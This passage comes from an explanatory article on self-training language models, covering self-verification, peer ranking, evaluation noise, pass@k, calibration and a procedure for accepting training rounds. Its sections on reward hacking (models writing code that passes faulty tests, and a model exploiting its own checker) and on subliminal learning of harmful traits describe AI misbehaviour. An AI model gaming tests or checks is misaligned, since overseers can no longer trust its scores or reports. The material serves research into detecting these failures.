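These are average gains in points over two tests per subject. The paper's abstract gives 16.7, 11.1 and 8.3 points for Qwen3-4B, but those are the sums of the gains on the two tests. Lee and Liang also applied the filter at test time to the untrained models, which takes up to 168 calls per problem. The trained models, using one call per problem, did better in five of six comparisons on mathematics.

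Self-verification can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. In He and colleagues' Countdown experiment, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B rose from above 60% to above 80% when trained with this reward. The base version improved with only one of the two checking prompts. Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own checker and the rewards became less accurate, but they then recovered. Countdown suits this method unusually well, so the result may not carry over to problems that are hard to check.

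### Agreement between models

A second model may catch mistakes that the first misses in its own solutions. Feng and colleagues had small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models rank their own solutions and one another's. In most cases, at least one of the other models chose better among a model's solutions than that model did itself.

In this training method, the three models answer each question in turn, and each sees the earlier answers. The last answer serves as the reference. Each earlier answer gets a score r, the amount by which it raises the log-probability of the reference. This is the measure used earlier for the contribution of reasoning, with the last answer in place of a known one. Each earlier model trains on its own answer with weight 1 / (1 + exp(r/3)), so a score of 3 gives a weight of 0.27 and a score of −3 gives 0.73. The last model trains on the reference with full weight. The order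 of the models changes every epoch.

| Test | Average gain, peer method | Average gain, majority vote and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SimulEq | 3.0 points | 0.1 points |
| MATH-500, numeric answers | 2.2 points | 0.2 points |
| MultiArith | 4.3 points | 1.2 points |

The models trained on the same questions they were later tested on, though without the answers. The gains therefore show how well the method adapts models to a known set of questions. Feng and colleagues leave testing on new questions to future work.

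Feng and colleagues' explanation for the gains is also doubtful. They argue that larger weights correct the models that disagree with the group. But a positive weight makes the model's own answer more likely, so the formula most strongly reinforces the answers that least support the reference. The improvement may come instead from the turns in which a model answers last, after seeing the other two attempts. Running the same procedure with equal weights would test this, but the published comparisons don't include it.

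### What a perfect answer check lets through

Even if a check makes no mistakes about the final output, the model still trains on every token that led to it, including reasoning that the check doesn't cover.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes a 2025 experiment on reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the designers didn't intend, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results. The researchers gave a model programming tasks in which one of the tests was wrong, along with a prompt that encouraged it to pass the tests at any cost. They removed every solution that hacked the tests, then trained the model on the remaining solutions without that prompt. After training, the model hacked more often than before, even on tasks like those it was trained on.

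The reasoning in the training samples is a likely explanation. About half of the samples mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. The model therefore learned to reason about the tests even though every sample ended in an honest solution.

The result also follows from the rule that training pushes a model toward the distribution its samples came from. The model wrote these samples under an encouraging prompt, so training moved its ordinary behaviour toward how it writes under that prompt. Filtering removed the finished hacks but kept everything else the prompt had changed. The training set had only 146 samples, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in a full training run.

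Azarbal, one of the researchers, describes a remedy called recontextualization, which reverses the change of prompt. The model generates solutions under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then is trained on them as responses to a more permissive prompt. This pushes the model toward careful behaviour even when the prompt would allow worse behaviour.

Traits can also pass between models through text that shows no sign of them, which a 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They deleted any output that contained anything other than numbers, then used the rest to fine-tune a student with the same base model. The student became more likely to name that animal as its favourite. In another version, a teacher that had picked up harmful tendencies wrote solutions to mathematics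 problems, and a student trained on the solutions with right answers acquired some of those tendencies. The effect did not appear when teacher and student had different base models.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) later repeated the number experiment on open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, and their results show how much the effect depends on the training set-up. LoRA saves computing resources during fine-tuning by leaving the original parameters fixed and training a small added component, whose size is set by the rank. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves when asked about animals, after learning from a teacher model with a preference for them. Before this training, it mentioned them 8.9% of the time.

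| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen …" | the same | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| "You are Qwen …" | empty | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT …" | the same | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT …" | empty | 13.0% | 13.0% | 10.8% |

The effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt changed. Nief and colleagues conclude that this is a fragile way of passing on behaviour. Still, LoRA is common and many products always use the same system prompt, so the conditions that produced 97.9% are plausible in practice. The replication tested preferences passed on through numbers, so it doesn't show whether harmful tendencies passed on through correct reasoning depend on the same conditions.

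Self-training always meets one of the conditions, because the teacher and student share a base model. The risk arises when the sampling model has a trait that the trained model should not have, perhaps from a prompt or an earlier round of training. Starting each round from the original model wouldn't remove the trait if the samples carry it.

Nief and colleagues describe a possible fix from earlier work, which is to leave out the tokens on which the teacher and student would make different predictions. This eliminated the effect in number sequences, but in reasoning those tokens may also be the ones worth learning from. A simpler precaution is to sample under the same prompt used in training.

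### Choosing checks and samples to read

If a program can check the answers, it should, because no substitute has matched an answer key over a long run. The remaining effort is better spent looking for ways a model can pass the check without solving the problem. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a useful test for this. If a model may be copying a hint from its prompt, the tester replaces the hint with a wrong one and sees whether the model still solves the problem. If the grader has a loophole, the tester closes it and grades the same output again. An output that passes only while the loophole is open counts as a hack.

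For problems without an answer key, majority voting is a reasonable start if the run is short and the model already solves many of the problems. Labelling 1% of the problems by hand, or about 174 for a set the size of DAPO, is worth the work because it shows when to stop training. It also helps to track the most common final answer across different problems. If "0" goes from 3% of all answers to 20%, the model is probably learning to produce matching samples rather than correct ones.

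A second check helps most when the wrong solutions it accepts are different from those the first accepts. If two checks each accept 30% of wrong solutions, 9% pass both when their errors are independent, but 30% pass both when they accept the same ones. A vote over rephrased questions complements a check of the reasoning, because the vote catches answers that change with the wording and the check can catch answers that stay the same but rest on bad reasoning. Asking the same model the same question again is less useful. A model from another family is a better second judge.

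Reading a random sample by hand gives a fair estimate of common flaws but can easily miss rare ones. A hundred random solutions have a 99% chance of including a flaw that affects one in twenty, but only a 63% chance of including one that affects one in a hundred. The rest of the reading should go to places where flaws are likely or costly:

- solutions on which two checks disagree
- lone successes on hard problems, which get the largest weights under methods such as MaxRL
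- reasoning that mentions tests, graders or hints
- right answers with unusually short reasoning

In the reward-hacking experiment, the researchers searched the reasoning for words such as "test" and "incorrect" and read the matches. They found two or three hacks that the automatic judge had missed, about 2% of a set that was supposed to contain none.

Reading the training text would not have revealed the model's preference for wolves, because the text was only numbers. The way to find a trait like that is to ask the trained model about things unrelated to its training, under the system prompt it will be used with, and compare its answers with the original model's.

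## Measuring whether the model has improved

A self-trained model can score higher on a test without having become better at solving problems. It may have learned to state its answers in the form the grader expects, or adapted to the wording of the test prompt. It may also be right more often on problems it already solved occasionally, which is useful but doesn't extend the range of problems it can solve. One score from before training and one from after aren't enough to separate these effects from one another or from chance.

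### Separating correctness from everything else

A model that trains on its own filtered solutions learns from their format, length and style as well as their correctness. An ungraded control measures how much those other features contribute. It is a second copy of the original model, trained with the same settings on the same number of samples, both right and wrong. If the control improves as much as the filtered model, filtering for correct answers has probably added little.

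Filtering also increases the share of easy problems in the training set. If a model attempts each of two problems 32 times, with solve rates of 0.9 and 0.1, filtering keeps about 29 solutions to the first and 3 to the second, while an ungraded set contains equal numbers of both. A random-selection control keeps the same number of solutions to each problem but picks them regardless of grade. If the filter discards unfinished solutions, the control should too. Otherwise, gains from learning to finish solutions could be mistaken for gains from learning to solve problems correctly.

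If accuracy is 40% before training, 46% with the ungraded control, 48% with the random-selection control and 52% with filtering, then 6 points of the 12-point gain come from training on the model's own text, 2 from the mix of problems and 4 from correctness. About 82% of the randomly selected solutions in the example above would be correct anyway, so the random and filtered training sets are similar. A small difference in accuracy between them therefore doesn't show that correctness is unimportant.

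Evaluators should also test the original model with its best sampling settings. For one of the Apple models discussed earlier, adjusting the temperature recovered about half the gain from simple self-distillation. If users can draw several samples or allow longer reasoning, evaluators should test the original model that way too.

### When the test produces the gain

*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) reports a long series of experiments in which several apparent gains resulted from how the models were tested. In the earliest experiments, Qwen3-4B trained on tasks it had written itself, and its scores rose on the training loop's own test questions. Most of the gain disappeared when Schröder graded the same models with a neutral request, a plain question with a short instruction about the answer's format, because the models had mainly adapted to the way questions were asked in the loop.

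The later experiments used a different method, in which the model wrote short Lua programs and predicted what each would print. Programs it got wrong at least once in four attempts went into the training set, with the true output from a Lua interpreter as the target. The model therefore learned from the interpreter's answers, including answers to problems it never solved, rather than from its own successes. Each round added programs to the set and retrained from the original model. Schröder ran this series of rounds four times with different seeds.

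The first exam contained 889 programs that the original model had failed to predict in four attempts. Schröder later drew a new exam of 2,340 programs without regard to what the model could do. The table shows averages over the four lineages.

| Programs in the training set | First exam | Fresh exam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 8.3% |
| 300 | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| 900 | 19.0% | 13.8% |
| 2,100 | 24.6% | 16.7% |

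The first round made no detectable difference on the fresh exam, although it produced the largest gain on the first exam. The first exam was made up of the model's failures, so it could show gains but hardly any losses. On the fresh exam, the model after the first round mispredicted about 72 of the 194 programs that the original model had predicted correctly, and correctly predicted about 82 that the original had missed. The second and third rounds added 5.0 and 2.9 points, and the confidence intervals for both exclude zero.

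The fresh exam shows that the model improved, but not that repeating the rounds helped. To test that, Schröder trained the original model once on 2,100 programs that it had written and selected itself. This model scored 14.6%, which was 2.1 points below the three-round result, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.2 to 4.6 points. The amount of data could therefore explain most or all of the gain.

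Random seeds also matter when comparing individual models. Retraining on the same data with new seeds gave almost the same average, 16.9%. But of the programs that only one of two models answered correctly, a retrained model got 87 and its counterpart with a different seed got 57. A standard significance test gives p = 0.008 for this difference, even though only the seed had changed.

Similar test questions can make a result look more certain than it is. The 889 programs in the first exam came from 25 templates. When Schröder treated the programs as independent, the gain from the third round was significant in all four lineages. With the shared templates taken into account, the gain was significant in only one or two.

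All of these scores come from models answering without reasoning first. With its thinking mode on, the untrained model scored at least 47.3% on the fresh exam, nearly three times as high as the best trained models. Training improved direct prediction, but the original model could already do much better by working through the programs.

### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Training raises A's solve rate to 90% and lowers B's to 0.1%.

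| Samples per problem, k | Average pass@k before | Average pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 128 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| 4,096 | above 0.99 | 0.99 |

The trained model is four times as accurate as the original when each gets one sample per problem, but the original overtakes it when each gets nine. Training could have this effect if one problem, A, needs an approach the model samples often and another, B, needs one it samples rarely. With eight training samples per problem, there is an 85% chance that none of the samples for B are correct, so training mostly strengthens the approach that works for A.

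The trained model can still solve B, but it needs about twenty times as many samples, so the deficit is large at k = 128 and almost gone at k = 4,096. The next round of self-training will still be less effective, because the chance of finding a correct solution to B in 32 samples has fallen from 48% to 3%.

### The dispute over pass@k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this crossover in models trained by reinforcement learning with an answer check. It compares the trained models with the originals on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models were more accurate with one sample, but the originals overtook them as k rose to the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k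 = 128.

Lucky guesses become more likely as k grows, so Yue and colleagues read solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25, so guessing doesn't explain the original model's coverage on that test. The original models also assigned a reasonably high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more likely to sample solutions it could already produce, while distillation from a stronger model can add new ones.

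Strozzi found a similar crossover with filtering alone. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), Qwen3-4B is given two examples of a text transformation and writes a small program to reproduce it. An interpreter checks the program on further examples, and the model trains on its own correct programs. On the easier tasks, the share solved within eight attempts rose by 6.4 points in the first round and 2.3 in the second. But with 64 attempts, the original model solved more tasks than the trained one in all four training runs.

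Several replies accept that the crossover happens but deny that it is inevitable. Strozzi describes the main counterexample, a 2025 method called ProRL, which trains for thousands of steps on varied tasks and periodically resets the reference model that limits drift. ProRL raised pass@k at every k tested and solved some problems that the original model never solved. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that standard training can't learn from a problem with no correct samples, but argues that a suitable sequence of problems can overcome this. The training objective also affects results with many samples. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that, with a perfect checker, MaxRL used test-time samples up to 20 times as efficiently as GRPO.

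Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Without truncation, a language model gives every output some probability, so with enough samples it would solve any problem that has a solution short enough to write. Saying that the original model "can't" solve a problem is therefore a claim about a particular number of samples. If training raises a solve rate from one in a million to one in two, the original model could already produce the solution, but nobody would have found it.

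### Measuring gains against an unchanged model

Even an unchanged model appears to learn and forget problems when it is tested twice. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by running an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B through the same tests as the trained models and treating any change in its results as noise.

The untrained model answered the same 200 mathematics problems twice, giving its single most likely answer each time. On the second run, 6 answers changed from wrong to right and 9 from right to wrong, as if the model had learned some problems and forgotten others. This setting, called temperature zero, should give the same answer every time, but the software processes many requests together, and the grouping can slightly change the calculations. In another test, sending the requests one at a time reduced the number of problems that switched between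 right and wrong from 16 to 4.

Counting newly solved problems is even less reliable. Researchers commonly count a problem as newly solved if the original model failed every attempt and the trained model succeeds at least once. But when the untrained model was tested twice, with 128 attempts per problem each time, it failed 25 AIME problems in the first test and solved 7 of them in the second. This is unsurprising for problems with very low solve rates. A model that solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts has a 53% chance of failing all 128 attempts, and then a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128.

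Xu and colleagues replaced this count with a statistical test for each problem. They pooled 11 evaluations of the untrained model, or 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested whether the trained model's solve rate was significantly higher. They found no improvements when they applied the test to the untrained model.

They then compared three rounds of training on solutions from different sources, with a similar number of examples in each case. The test set was the 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME. The untrained model had solved 22 of them at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

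| Training solutions | Change in accuracy | Improved, of the 22 rarely solved | Improved, of the other 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own, matching the majority vote (3 seeds) | −1.5 to +3.3 points | 0 to 2 | 3 to 17 |
| Own, matching the answer key (1 seed) | +1.8 points | 2 | 9 |
| Stronger model's, matching the key (3 seeds) | +13.0 to +15.8 points | 8 to 11 | 25 or 26 |

Self-training improved the model's performance on few of the problems it rarely solved, while training on the stronger model's solutions improved it on up to half of them. On the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, the difference between the two methods was not significant. These results support the view that self-training mainly reinforces solutions the model can already find easily, but the experiment covered only three short rounds on one model.

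Average accuracy can also rise while the model gets worse on many problems. On another 1,163 problems, chosen because the untrained model's success on them was uncertain, training with the answer key raised average accuracy by 5.6 points. But the trained model mostly failed on 106 problems that it had solved at least half the time before training. An unchanged model typically showed 8 such losses. Losses are easy to see on problems chosen this way, so these figures overstate how much a model would forget on an ordinary test.

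The same study shows why one training run isn't enough. With majority voting, three runs with different seeds changed accuracy on a smaller test by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. The study also found that models trained on the stronger model's solutions adopted its longer style, which raised the share of answers cut off by the token limit from 16.5% to 65.3%. Someone who ignored the cut-offs would have concluded that this training destroyed the most abilities.

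As of October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes the question of whether training gives models new abilities as debated. The evidence here suggests that short runs of filtering or standard reinforcement learning mostly make solutions the model could already produce more likely. ProRL's results suggest that longer training can raise pass@k above the original model's, and a curriculum or a different objective may also help. Showing that a particular run did so requires many samples and a comparison with the original model.

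### Abilities that practice questions don't test

Two ways of training a model can lead to equal performance on questions like those in training but very different performance on other uses of the same knowledge. Jiantong Xu (2026), in *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides*, taught a 2-billion-parameter model two invented rules about a fictional battery. In one version, the model wrote solutions to 128 practice questions with a sheet of the rules in its prompt. In the other, the prompt also included a worked solution. Each version was then trained on its own solutions that reached the correct final answer, without the sheet or the worked solution in the input.

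| Test questions with new numbers | Rule sheet only | Rule sheet and worked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a rule once, as in practice | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Work backwards to find an unknown in a rule | 62.5% | 47.9% |
| Apply a rule twice in sequence | 58.3% | 23.6% |

A test that used only the first kind of question would have missed this gap. Part of the gap arises because a model that can see the worked solution writes shorter solutions of its own, which leaves it less text to learn from. Jiantong Xu gave the worked-solution version extra training passes to make up for this, which reduced the gap on another set of two-step questions from 24.3 to 16.3 points. With newly sampled solutions, the remaining gap was 6.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Worked solutions may therefore still do some harm at equal amounts of training, but how much is uncertain.

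The trained models also still showed an effect of the sampling prompt. After training with worked solutions, they referred to a worked solution or rule sheet in 76–85% of their answers, although they had been given neither.

Training on the rule sheet alone also made the model worse at recognizing when it could not answer. Twelve test questions asked about a part of the battery for which the model had no rule, so the correct response was that the value could not be determined. The untrained model gave that response to 4 of the 12 in each of two tests. After six passes of training, two trained models never gave it, and usually applied a learned rule or a familiar one instead. Twelve questions are too few to measure the loss precisely. But every practice question had an answer, so the filter never kept an example of the model declining to give one. Self-teachers that suppressed uncertainty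 words similarly damaged reasoning on unfamiliar problems.

### The cost to calibration

A model that makes mistakes is easier to use if its confidence shows which answers to check. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The expected calibration error measures how far a model is from being well calibrated. It sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the differences, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets half of them right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

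*EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) argues that training only on correct solutions makes models overconfident, because the training data includes none of their mistakes. Its method trains the model to write only the correct solutions, but also to judge whether a solution is correct, with "yes" as the target for correct solutions and "no" for incorrect ones. The confidence score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The table shows the calibration error on MATH, where lower is better.

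| Model | Before | STaR | EPICAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

On one test, STaR nearly tripled Qwen3-4B's calibration error but changed the other models' errors only slightly, sometimes reducing them. On GSM8K, the same training reduced Qwen3-4B's error from 0.364 to 0.099. These results therefore don't show that STaR worsens calibration in general.

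EPICAR had a lower calibration error than STaR on four of the six models, including the three largest. It did worse on the two smallest, and Yeom and colleagues attribute this to those models' limited reasoning ability. Even Qwen3-8B was less well calibrated on GSM8K after EPICAR, with an error of 0.364 compared with 0.215 after STaR. But it became better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, so its confidence scores were still useful for choosing which answers to check. Anyone who relies on a model's confidence should therefore measure its calibration again after training, on the kind of problem the model will face.

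### Accepting or rejecting a round

A rule that accepts any improvement on a validation set is too lenient. In one of Schröder's series, such a rule accepted all twelve new models, but two of them scored no higher than their predecessors on the separate exam, and one of those scored lower. The following procedure is stricter.

1. **Decide in advance what counts as success.** Choose pass@1 if people will use one answer, or pass@k if a reliable checker will choose among k. Set the smallest gain that would justify the change.
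2. **Prepare a fresh exam.** Draw problems from many sources or templates, and don't select them by what the current model gets wrong. With 500 problems and one answer to each, the difference between two independent scores near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so detecting a smaller gain takes more problems or several answers to each.
3. **Test the current model repeatedly.** Use a neutral prompt and the sampling settings that work best on separate validation problems. The variation between tests shows how much change to expect from noise.
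4. **Train the new model and its controls.** Use at least three seeds for the filtered data and three for a random selection of the same size and mix. Include an ungraded control in the first round, when the model is most likely to be learning the format.
5. **Test every model in the same way.** Record answer lengths and the share cut off by the token limit. If that share rises sharply, raise the limit and test again.
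6. **Check for losses.** Look at problems the current model usually solves, tasks that combine practised steps, questions with no determinable answer, and calibration. If there will be another round, also measure how many hard problems yield a right solution at the planned number of samples.
7. **Make the decision.** Accept the round if the average gain over the current model reaches the minimum, is clearly larger than the variation between tests and seeds, and exceeds the gain from random selection, with no unacceptable loss in step 6. If random selection does just as well, try a better prompt or ordinary format training before paying for more graded samples. Otherwise keep the current model, and draw a new exam before testing a revised method.
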